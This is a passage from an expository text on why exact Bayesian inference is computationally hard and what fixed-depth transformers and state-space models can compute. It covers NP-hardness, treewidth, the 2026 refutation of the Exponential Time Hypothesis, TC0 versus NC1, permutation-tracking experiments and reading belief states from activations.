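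$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in F}\;\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,f(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big],$$

where *F* is the set of functions the architecture can represent and *p* is the posterior predictive. The price λ has gone, because the network's fixed size takes the place of an adjustable cost. Once the analyst has named the architecture and the training distribution, nothing is left to tune, and the difference between *f*\* and *p* is the forecast. The network in the two-bag game is a tiny solved case.

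This reply is correct, but it does not answer the objection for the models that psychologists have carried over so far. No one has shown how to compute the fitted quantities (*N*, *b*, λ and β) from the known ones (layers and widths). Finding *f*\* for a network of realistic size is also infeasible, and PARITY shows that training may not find it even when it exists. When a model reasons in text before answering, the amount of computation is once again a choice, so the adjustable penalty on computation returns. The objection is therefore much weaker for small networks on artificial tasks, where *f*\* is sometimes computable, but it applies almost fully to a claim that GPT-4 behaves as if it drew five samples.

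## How hard exact Bayesian inference is for any computer

Resource-rational models assume that exact inference requires more computation than the reasoner can do. A computer can solve the mammogram problem with a few arithmetic operations, but the assumption becomes realistic as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Complexity theory, the study of how running time grows with the size of a problem, shows that no computer can do exact inference efficiently in general, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. This limit applies to all neural networks, because they are computations too.

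### Bayesian networks and logic puzzles

A Bayesian network represents the joint probabilities of many variables compactly. It consists of a graph without cycles, in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and a table for each variable giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the table entries gives the probability of any complete outcome:

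$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i).$$

In the mammogram example, cancer is the parent of both test results. Inference means computing the posterior of one variable from the observed values of others.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, as Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) recount in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three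 variables or their negations by "or".

Any such formula can become a Bayesian network. Each of the *n* logical variables becomes a fair coin, and each clause becomes a node that is true exactly when the clause is satisfied. A chain of "and" nodes then combines the clauses one at a time, because a single "and" node with every clause as a parent would need a table that doubles in size with each clause. The last node, *A*, is true exactly when the formula is, so

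$$P(A=\text{true})=\frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}.$$

In the formula "(*x* or *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*)", each clause rules out one of the eight assignments, so *A* has a probability of 6/8. For a formula with hundreds of variables, finding out whether the probability is above zero means finding out whether any assignment makes the formula true. An algorithm that did this in polynomial time for every network could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which would prove that P = NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In December 2026, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, ranked the question as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

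Multiplying the exact probability by 2ⁿ also gives the number of solutions, and counting solutions is believed to be much harder than finding one. The class of such counting problems is called #P, and Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is #P-hard.

Without evidence, an approximate answer is easier to get than an exact one, because 10,000 simulations of the network estimate the probability of *A* with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But Bayesian reasoning conditions on evidence, and if the evidence is rare, almost every simulation contradicts it and is useless. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a posterior to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard.

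A small addition to the network shows why. Suppose we add a switch that is on or off with equal probability, and the evidence can arise in only two ways. Either the switch is on and the formula is true, or the switch is off and all *n* coins and ten extra coins land heads. If the formula has no solution, the switch must be off, so the posterior probability that it is on is zero. If the formula has at least one solution, that probability is at least 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. An estimate that is wrong by 49 percentage points would still be enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

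A transformer's work on an input grows roughly with the square of the input's length, so a transformer that answered every such question correctly would be a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Training a larger network for each input length doesn't avoid the difficulty if the networks' size grows only polynomially. That conclusion relies on a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, known as NP ⊄ P/poly, which allows a different program for each length. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this stronger assumption. A chain of thought wouldn't help either, unless its length could grow faster than any polynomial. The fixed number of layers imposes tighter limits on a single pass, which theorists describe with the circuit classes TC0 and NC1, but NP-hardness applies however the layers are arranged.

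### Chains, grids and treewidth

Many Bayesian networks are easy, and the shape of the graph explains much of the difference. Consider a chain of 30 yes/no variables, each depending only on the one before. The obvious way to find the probability of the last variable is to sum over every combination of the other 29, which takes more than 500 million terms. But the first variable affects the third only through the second. One can therefore compute the second variable's probabilities, forget the first variable and move on:

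$$P(x_{t+1})=\sum_{x_t}P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)\,P(x_t).$$

Each step takes four multiplications, so the whole chain takes 116. With the same shortcut, exact inference takes little computation in a hidden Markov model, a process that moves among unseen states and emits visible symbols.

In a 30-by-30 grid of yes/no variables, each of the 900 variables might depend directly on its neighbours, as pixels do in some models of images. A calculation that works through the grid row by row can discard a variable once it has processed all of that variable's neighbours, but about 30 variables always separate the finished part from the rest. These are correlated, so the calculation needs a table with an entry for every combination of their values, which is more than a billion entries. A chain of 900 yes/no variables would need only about 3,600 multiplications.

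Treewidth measures this difference. It is defined on the moralized graph, which connects any two parents of the same child and drops the directions of the arrows. The variables are grouped into overlapping sets, called bags, and the bags are arranged in a tree. Every variable and every edge must lie inside some bag, and the bags containing any one variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. A chain has treewidth 1, with two neighbouring variables in each bag, while a *g*-by-*g* grid has treewidth *g*.

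The junction-tree algorithm, the usual method in Bayesian-network software, takes time that is linear in the size of the network but exponential in its treewidth. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. The ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with *n* variables.

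Their proof built on a theorem by Dániel Marx about constraint problems, in which variables can take many values and each constraint lists the allowed pairs. Kwisthout and colleagues turned these problems into Bayesian networks in much the same way as the 3-SAT example, but they arranged the "and" nodes along the tree of bags so that the treewidth rose by at most three. Under the ETH, no algorithm that accepts every network can then run in time

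$$f(G)\cdot\lVert B\rVert^{\,o(w/\log w)},$$

where *w* is the treewidth of the moralized graph *G*, ‖*B*‖ is the number of bits needed to describe the network and *f* is any computable function. The *o* means that the exponent grows more slowly than *w*/log *w*. The junction-tree algorithm would therefore be close to the best possible. But the theorem left open whether algorithms could exploit some other feature of particular networks, such as the way their arrows are arranged.

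### What changed in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the ETH is false. A second refutation followed in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

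The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so for any constant *c* the algorithm eventually beats $2^{cn}$.

The theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues has the form "if fast inference is possible, the ETH is false". The theorem is still true, but because the ETH is false, it no longer rules out fast inference. Fast inference may still be impossible, since the consequences of a false hypothesis can be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Some consequences of the ETH have turned out to be false. Researchers had used the ETH to rule out a certain kind of fast algorithm for Cluster Editing, the problem of turning a graph into separate, fully connected clusters with at most *k* edge changes. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) provides such an algorithm.

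The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results do not depend on the ETH. The new running time still grows far faster than any polynomial. Kwisthout and colleagues noted in 2010 that an algorithm of this kind would contradict the ETH but not P ≠ NP.

The refutation removed the support for the claim that difficulty grows nearly exponentially with treewidth, but not for the weaker claim that high treewidth can make inference hard. Without assuming the ETH, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that for any family of graphs whose treewidth grows without limit, some choice of probabilities makes inference take more than polynomial time, even with yes/no variables. They assumed instead that NP ⊄ P/poly, along with a conjecture about how large a grid a graph of high treewidth must contain, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved.

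*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis rules out algorithms whose running time has an exponent equal to the formula's length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not that fast, so they don't refute it. If it is true, many old lower bounds return with slightly smaller exponents.

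For inference, a hypothesis about cliques looks more direct. A clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to one another. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a proposal by Stefan Szeider which implies that no algorithm can find a clique of *k* vertices in an *n*-vertex graph in time $F(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, for any computable *F*. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, show how to write the clique problem as a Bayesian network, with *k* variables that each pick a vertex and further nodes that check every pair. If the "and" nodes follow the bags as in the 2010 proof, the treewidth stays within a few units of *k*. An inference algorithm fast enough to contradict the 2010 theorem would then find cliques faster than Szeider's proposal allows. This appears to restore the theorem, but it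 relies on a hypothesis only weeks old, whereas the ETH had gone unrefuted for 27 years.

None of this affects inference at practical sizes. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's best version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input that large. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same general design gives any speedup on 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method in practical 3-SAT solvers.

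### Lower bounds on computing attention

Results about transformers themselves have also relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). According to the SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with *k* variables per clause, in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. The SETH implies the ETH, so the refutation shows that the SETH is false too.

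*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, published by Saha, Ye and colleagues in March 2026, used the SETH to show that running a transformer with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer on *N* tokens takes essentially *LHN*² steps when the token vectors are short, so no shortcut could do much better than computing each head separately. The paper also derived this bound from the 3-OV Hypothesis, which is about how long it takes to search a list of binary vectors for three that have no position where all contain a one. This is a weaker assumption than the SETH, so the bound could hold even if the SETH is false. When the token vectors are about as long as the text, a separate bound on the number of arithmetic operations needs neither assumption.

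These bounds concern the time needed to compute attention, not the accuracy of the resulting beliefs. They matter for forecasts about architectures that use less compute, because if exact attention needs about *N*² steps, any method that uses substantially fewer must give a wrong output on some input. A forecast that relied on the SETH for the *N*² requirement now needs another premise.

### From worst cases to particular errors

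If P ≠ NP, any network that runs in polynomial time must get infinitely many inference questions wrong. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them with a list and get an efficient exact algorithm. But this argument doesn't show which questions the network gets wrong, and they could all involve contrived formulas that nobody would ask about. NP-hardness also doesn't imply an error at any particular question length, since a large enough lookup table can answer every question up to a fixed length.

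Treewidth is a better starting point for a forecast because an analyst can compute it for a small network before measuring any beliefs. An experimenter could keep the number of variables fixed, vary the treewidth and predict that the error will grow with it. The experimenter would have to choose the probabilities carefully, because any graph can carry probabilities that make all its variables independent, and inference is then trivial whatever the treewidth (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009, *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*). Forecasting errors in language models is harder because nobody knows the graph behind ordinary text, or whether its treewidth is usually low.

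A transformer can fail even on a problem with low treewidth, because treewidth measures how hard a problem is for a general algorithm, and an architecture can add difficulties of its own. For example, transformers struggle to learn PARITY on long inputs. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. An ordinary program solves it in a single pass by keeping a running value that flips at each 1, and PARITY written this way has treewidth 2.

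Even where treewidth correctly predicts that a network will make errors, it doesn't give their direction. Suppose a network can't track whether two positive mammogram readings came from independent tests or from one image read twice. If it always treats them as independent, it puts the chance of cancer at about 50%, which is far too high when the second reading repeats the first. If it always ignores the second reading, its estimate stays at 9%, which is far too low when the tests were independent. The graph is the same whichever shortcut the network uses, so predicting the direction requires knowing which shortcut it has learned.

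## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is, like PARITY, trivial for an ordinary program but hard for a transformer. Suppose the ball starts under one of five cups and a text lists a thousand swaps, such as cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5. A program can follow the ball in one pass by updating a single number. A transformer with 40 layers has only 40 rounds of computation for the thousand swaps, so it must work on many of them at once, before it has the results of the earlier ones. Some problems apparently can't be split up this way, and circuit complexity is the study of which ones can.

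### Circuits and threshold gates

A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of steps the circuit takes if all gates on the same level work at once. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length. They usually require that a simple program can generate the circuit for any length, because otherwise a designer could build the answers to problems that no program can solve into the wiring.

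Limiting a circuit's depth does little to restrict what it can compute unless its size is also limited. A circuit that stores the answer to every possible input has a depth of about three, but it needs about 2ⁿ gates for inputs of *n* bits. TC0 and NC1 therefore include only circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the input length.

TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least *k* of them are 1 (or at most *k*, in the opposite version). PARITY, the problem of deciding whether an input has an odd number of 1s, is in TC0. One row of gates tests whether the input contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to the input length *n*. A second row compares neighbouring tests to find the exact count, and a last gate outputs 1 if the count is odd. Longer inputs need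 a wider circuit, but the depth stays the same.

In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. The depth has to grow with such gates because an output at depth 10 can depend on at most 1,024 inputs. A tree of two-input gates can do the same counting as a threshold gate, so NC1 contains all of TC0. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

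### From layers to circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that everything a transformer computes in one pass over a text lies in TC0. They assume that each vector inside the transformer has a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the text. That is enough bits for one position to point to a few others, but too few to store the whole text in one vector. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit.

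Some parts of a layer, such as the MLP or the comparison of a query with a key, handle only one or two vectors at a time. Their input has *c* log₂ *n* bits for some constant *c*, so it can take only *n*ᶜ different values, and a circuit of depth 3 can implement a lookup table that covers all of them. With *n* = 1,024 tokens and *c* = 2, the input has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows.

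Attention must also add up *n* numbers, one from each position. A lookup table for this would be far too large, but threshold gates can add *n* such numbers in a constant depth, $d_\oplus$. One layer then takes a depth of 3 to compare the query with every key, $d_\oplus$ to add up the match scores, 3 to turn each score into a weighted value, $d_\oplus$ to add up those values, and 3 for the MLP. The initial conversion of tokens into vectors takes another 3. For a transformer with *d* layers, the total is

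$$3+(9+2d_\oplus)\,d .$$

The circuit's depth does not depend on the text length *n*. A 40-layer transformer corresponds to a circuit of depth 363 + 80$d_\oplus$ whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. Extra attention heads run in parallel, so they add gates but no depth. The proof does not depend on the values of the weights, so this is an architectural limit in the strict sense.

Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16, which in theory makes them weaker than models with logarithmic precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that transformers with constant precision fall into AC0, the version of TC0 without threshold gates. AC0 circuits cannot determine whether most of their inputs are 1. Transformers with constant precision are this limited because a head that spreads its attention evenly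 over *n* tokens needs weights of 1/*n*, which round to zero once *n* is large enough.

State-space models look more sequential, because they update a state token by token. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, showed that the common versions have the same limit. Starting from an empty state, the update $S_t=S_{t-1}A_t+v_tB_t$ unrolls into

$$S_t=\sum_{j\le t} v_jB_j\,A_{j+1}A_{j+2}\cdots A_t .$$

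Each term in this sum can be computed independently, so a circuit can compute all of them at once if it can multiply the matrices quickly. In Mamba, a popular state-space model, the matrices are diagonal, so multiplying them only requires multiplying a list of numbers for each diagonal entry, which TC0 circuits can do. An older model, S4, uses the same matrix at every step, and TC0 circuits can also compute powers of a fixed matrix. The argument fails for general matrices that change from token to token. It also fails for classic recurrent networks, because they apply a nonlinear function at every step, so the update doesn't unroll into a sum.

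### The ball as a hidden state

The cup game is an inference problem. Let the hidden state be the position of the ball. At each step the process picks one of the 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five cups at random, prints its name and carries it out. The observer's belief state $b_t$ is a list of five probabilities. Every permutation is equally likely wherever the ball is, so its name is no evidence about the ball's earlier position, and Bayes' rule only moves the probabilities around:

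$$b_t=P_{\pi_t}\,b_{t-1}=P_{\pi_t}P_{\pi_{t-1}}\cdots P_{\pi_1}\,b_0 ,$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix that carries out the permutation π. If the observer starts with a 60% belief in one cup and 10% in each of the others, the belief state will always contain one 60% and four 10%s. The only question is which cup has the 60%, and the answer depends on the product of all the permutations so far.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that computing such products is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other NC1 problem translates into it. His construction uses the fact that the order of permutations matters. Suppose a permutation α is applied only if a condition *x* is true, and a permutation β only if *y* is true. Doing α, doing β, undoing α and then undoing β computes "*x* and *y*", because everything cancels if either condition is false, while the cups can end up rearranged if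 both are true. With five cups, α and β can be chosen so that each moves all five cups in a cycle and the result does too. The result can then serve as α in the next gate up. A circuit of depth *D* becomes a list of about 4ᴰ permutations, which is *n*² when *D* is log₂ *n*. With four cups or fewer, this nesting eventually cancels out.

A transformer that held the exact belief state at every length would therefore solve every NC1 problem within TC0. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer or diagonal state-space model with a fixed number of layers can do this. Merrill and colleagues show that the same structure occurs in less artificial tasks, such as following a chess game from moves that name only the squares, running code that swaps variables, or working out who has which coin after a series of trades.

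The errors cannot be confined to contrived lists of permutations. Any list $g_1,\dots,g_n$ can be randomized by choosing random permutations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, replacing $g_1$ with "$g_1$, then $h_1$", and replacing each later $g_i$ with "undo $h_{i-1}$, then $g_i$, then $h_i$". The new list is random, but every *h* except the last cancels, so undoing $h_n$ at the end gives the original answer. If a fixed-depth network found the ball in 90% of random lists at every length, one could randomize any list many times, run the network on each version and take the majority answer, all in constant depth. That would again solve every NC1 problem in TC0 (in the versions of these classes that allow unrelated circuits for different lengths). The network's accuracy on random lists must therefore fall below 90% at infinitely many lengths.

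So far nothing in the text depends on where the ball is, so next-token training doesn't reward a network for tracking it. Suppose the starting cup is known, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the game ends and the text names the cup with the ball. The ideal predictor puts the whole 1% on the correct cup. A network with no information about where the ball is minimizes its log loss by putting 0.2% on each of the five cups. This adds 0.01 × log₂ 5, or 0.023 bits of loss per token, to about 6.9 bits that no predictor can avoid. Given that the game ends, the network's belief in the correct cup is 20% when it should be 100%. So if training finds the best predictor available to the network, we can predict from the architecture that the network will have too little confidence in the right answer.

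*A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about prediction based on the cup game. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, there is a hidden Markov model whose predictions can't be approximated by any transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads and fixed head size and precision. The paper's measure of error ignores differences of about 1% in a probability, so rounding can't explain the failure.

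The theorem is weaker than "cannot approximate" suggests, because Yang and colleagues show that errors exist, but not that they are large or that they start at any practical length. The measure caps the error at each step *t* at 1 and then multiplies it by 2⁻ᵗ, so a transformer that predicted perfectly for 100 steps and failed completely afterwards would have a total error of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A fixed configuration with fixed precision also has only finitely many possible weight settings, so if none of them is exact, the smallest error must be above zero.

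### When old evidence fades

In many processes, old evidence matters less over time, so a short memory is enough. For example, suppose a machine has two hidden states, switches between them with a probability of 22.5% at each step, and emits noisy symbols. Two observers start with different beliefs about its state and see the same symbols. Each symbol adds the same amount to both observers' log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities), so the difference between them stays the same. Accounting for a possible switch then shrinks the difference to at most 1 − 2 × 0.225 = 0.55 of its size. After ten steps, at most 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, of the original difference is left.

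A network that reads only the last ten symbols is like an observer who started from even odds ten steps ago. If the exact belief at that point was 1,000 to 1, the network's belief now differs from the exact belief by less than half a percentage point. A single attention layer can reach all ten symbols, however long the text is.

For the cup game, the shrinking factor is 1. A permutation moves probabilities between cups without evening them out, so a mistake about the first swap is just as harmful after a thousand more. Following only the last twenty permutations doesn't help locate the ball, because it could have been under any cup before them.

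Persistent evidence is not enough to cause errors, however. When an observer estimates a coin's bias, the first flip always counts as much as the latest. But the order of the flips doesn't matter, so the belief depends only on how many came up heads, which one attention head can obtain by averaging. Fixed depth should therefore cause errors mainly where old evidence never loses weight and the effect of each symbol depends on the symbols before it. An analyst can check both conditions from the definition of the process before training any network.

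### Permutation tracking in trained networks

The theorem doesn't give an input length at which a particular model will fail. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge in the 2022 paper that their bound applies only to large enough inputs and doesn't rule out success on short ones. The required length could be very large. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so the proof's lookup table for a single vector would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. Circuits that do the arithmetic directly would be much smaller, but the example shows that "polynomial size" implies little about a real model.

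A construction gives more usable numbers. Composing permutations does not require going from left to right. A network can combine neighbours in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,024 permutations to one in ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can do this, and that

$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers are enough to follow any process with finitely many states and deterministic updates for *n* symbols. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.) These are guarantees of what some setting of the weights can do, and a cleverer method might get further with the same depth.

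Experiments can show what training finds. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks to output the running result of a list of operations, using three sets of 60 operations each so that the size of the set would not affect the comparison:

- addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter;
- a set where order matters but the problem is still in TC0;
- the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, which form an NC1-complete problem.

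The experiments measured the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy on sequences of up to about 20 operations. A one-layer recurrent network reached that accuracy on all three sets at every length. On the two sets where order matters, transformers and the state-space models S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The transformers needed at least as many layers as the state-space models, and often more.

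The theory predicts the result for the permutations but not the result for the middle set, because constant-depth circuits can solve that problem. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures may compute only part of TC0, or that training fails to find a solution that exists, as happens with PARITY. Either way, a problem's membership in TC0 does not guarantee accurate beliefs, and whether order matters predicted the need for depth better than the boundary between the classes did.

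The 2025 experiments by Merrill and Sabharwal measured the relationship with depth more precisely. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of the same 60 permutations, with lengths of up to 1,024. For each network they found the last position *n* at which accuracy was at least 95%, and they kept the best of several runs. The best-fitting line was

$$d=4.8\log_2 n-15.8,$$

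with an *r*² of 0.93. On this line, 6 layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310, so doubling the length takes 4.8 more layers.

Extra width helped far less than extra depth. In six-layer networks, widening the vectors from 128 to 1,024 numbers raised the reachable length from about 9 to about 30. If the fitted trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors of about 2⁴⁹ numbers to match the 24-layer one.

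Theory correctly predicted that the number of layers needed would grow as the logarithm of the length, with a slope of 4 for one construction and 8 for another, close to the measured 4.8. But it guarantees only 16 symbols for 24 layers, about a twentieth of what the trained networks handled, so a forecast of the failure length has to take its constants from measurements. The fitted line predicts that a 32-layer network with the same training would track about 1,000 permutations. No comparable line exists for language models, whose training includes little text of this kind and doesn't supply the correct answer at every position.

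### More layers, filler tokens and written steps

A trained transformer can get more computation in several ways. It can run the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding weights. It can receive meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, whose positions allow more parallel work. Or it can write a chain of thought. The table collects results from Merrill and Sabharwal, Kolaitis and Sengupta, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). The results assume that precision is logarithmic and that TC0 and NC1 differ, and some rows use an idealized attention that splits its weight evenly among the best matches. TC1 is TC0 with a depth that may grow with log *n*.

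| Addition to a fixed stack of layers | What the transformer can then solve | Five cups at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | No |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC0 | No |
| About log *n* written steps | Only problems in TC0 | No |
| About log *n* repetitions of a block | Problems in TC1, including all finite-state tracking | Yes |
| About *n* written steps | At most what a computer can do in about *n*² time | Yes |
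| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly what a computer can do in polynomial time | Yes |

Filler tokens don't help with the cups because they add parallel computation but no further rounds. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that with filler tokens and enough bits to tell positions apart, what a transformer can compute depends only on its depth and numerical precision, not on the type of attention or the width of the vectors. Repeating a block about (log *n*)ᵏ times raises the class of problems it can solve from TC0 to TCᵏ.

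A chain of thought helps because each written token becomes input to the first layer. For the cup game, the model can write down the ball's position after every permutation, so each pass only has to combine one position with one permutation. This takes *n* steps. A model that can reliably compose 20 permutations in one pass could write a position after every twentieth and process a thousand permutations in 50 steps. But the number of steps has to grow faster than log *n*, or the whole computation stays within TC0.

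The bound therefore doesn't apply to reasoning models, or to any model that can write a short program and run it. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof excludes models that condition on their own earlier output. The bound still applies to every belief formed in a single pass: the probabilities at each token, the hidden activations, and answers given without written reasoning. A model that reasons in text still has to write enough of the right steps. Whether it does can't be proved from its architecture, because the length of its reasoning depends on training and on the prompt.

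Having enough steps also doesn't ensure that each step is right. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track permutations by writing out each state. How well the trained model handles problems longer than those it trained on depends on the operations. If they are rotations of a ring of cups, exactly one moves the ball from cup 2 to cup 5, and the model works on much longer problems. If they are all 120 permutations of five cups, 24 of them make that move. These near matches spread the model's attention, and it then works only up to a constant multiple of its training length. The paper also proved that the model can extend its range by training on its own solutions, doubling the length each round. We can therefore also predict that a fixed model will make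 errors beyond some multiple of its training length, and sooner for operations with many near matches.

### Recurrent layers that escape the bound

In the cups example, the belief update multiplies the old belief by a matrix that depends on the current symbol. A linear recurrent layer can do exactly this if its transition matrix can depend on the token and need not be diagonal. Merrill and colleagues made only this change to S4, and the new version learned to track permutations with a single layer, as the classic recurrent network had.

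*M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes several less drastic changes from other groups. If all the multipliers in a linear layer are positive, its state can shrink but never change sign, so the layer cannot solve even PARITY. Allowing multipliers down to −1 removes that obstacle. Other designs build the transition matrix from simple reflections. Swapping two objects is a reflection, and any permutation of *k* objects takes at most *k* − 1 swaps, so *k* − 1 reflections per token can represent any such permutation.

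Mishra and colleagues returned to nonlinear recurrence but made the network's state a matrix instead of the much smaller vector used in older designs. The network tracked permutations of three objects perfectly on sequences longer than those in training. Tracking three objects is a TC0 problem, so this result doesn't show that the design can solve problems outside TC0. That claim rests on their argument that its layers can express anything an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network can.

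A 7-billion-parameter hybrid of attention layers and the new nonlinear layers had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error based on log loss) 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than a similar hybrid with linear recurrent layers. Replacing just one recurrent layer in an existing hybrid gave comparable gains in accuracy. However, nonlinear layers are slow to train on parallel hardware because they have to process the text in order.

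The forecast for a model that mixes layer types depends on details that its developer may not publish. A model that combines attention with diagonal state-space layers is still in TC0, because a fixed stack of TC0 layers is in TC0, but adding even one nonlinear recurrent layer invalidates this argument.

### If TC0 equals NC1

The proof that transformers lie in TC0 needs no conjecture, but the conclusion that they cannot track five cups at every length depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is far from proved. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still open in August 2026 whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. NC1 is a subset of those problems, so nobody had separated it from TC0 either. In a talk on threshold circuits, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list as open the even more basic question of whether any problem in NEXP, where checking a solution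 may take exponential time, lies outside TC0. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October concerned 3-SAT and doesn't settle any of these questions, but it shows that a widely used conjecture can be false.

If TC0 equals NC1, some family of constant-depth circuits can track the cups. Some family of fixed-depth transformers with filler tokens and growing precision can then track them too, by the equivalence that Svete and colleagues proved. But those transformers might need thousands of layers, and gradient descent might never find their weights. It would also still be true that the measured networks needed about five more layers each time the length doubled. At practical lengths, those measurements are a better basis for a forecast than the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

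## How an attention layer approximates a Bayesian update

Circuit theory suggests that a transformer with a fixed number of layers will eventually lose track of the ball under the cups, but it doesn't predict what the network will believe instead. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues derived such a belief for a much smaller problem by working out how the attention formula would distort Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with the activations of trained networks, building on an earlier finding that an analyst can read a small transformer's beliefs from its activations.

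### Reading beliefs from activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models with three to five hidden states. For processes this small, a researcher can calculate the exact belief state after every possible sequence. With three hidden states, the belief state is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal belief in all three. Every new symbol moves the point, and for a process called Mess3, the points that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

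The networks never saw the hidden states. Shai and colleagues recorded the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer adds its output to. They fitted a linear map from its 64 numbers to the three exact probabilities, and the map reproduced the fractal. A map from 64 numbers could fit by accident, so they also fitted one on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where it worked about as well. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fitted map put every sequence near the centre of the triangle.

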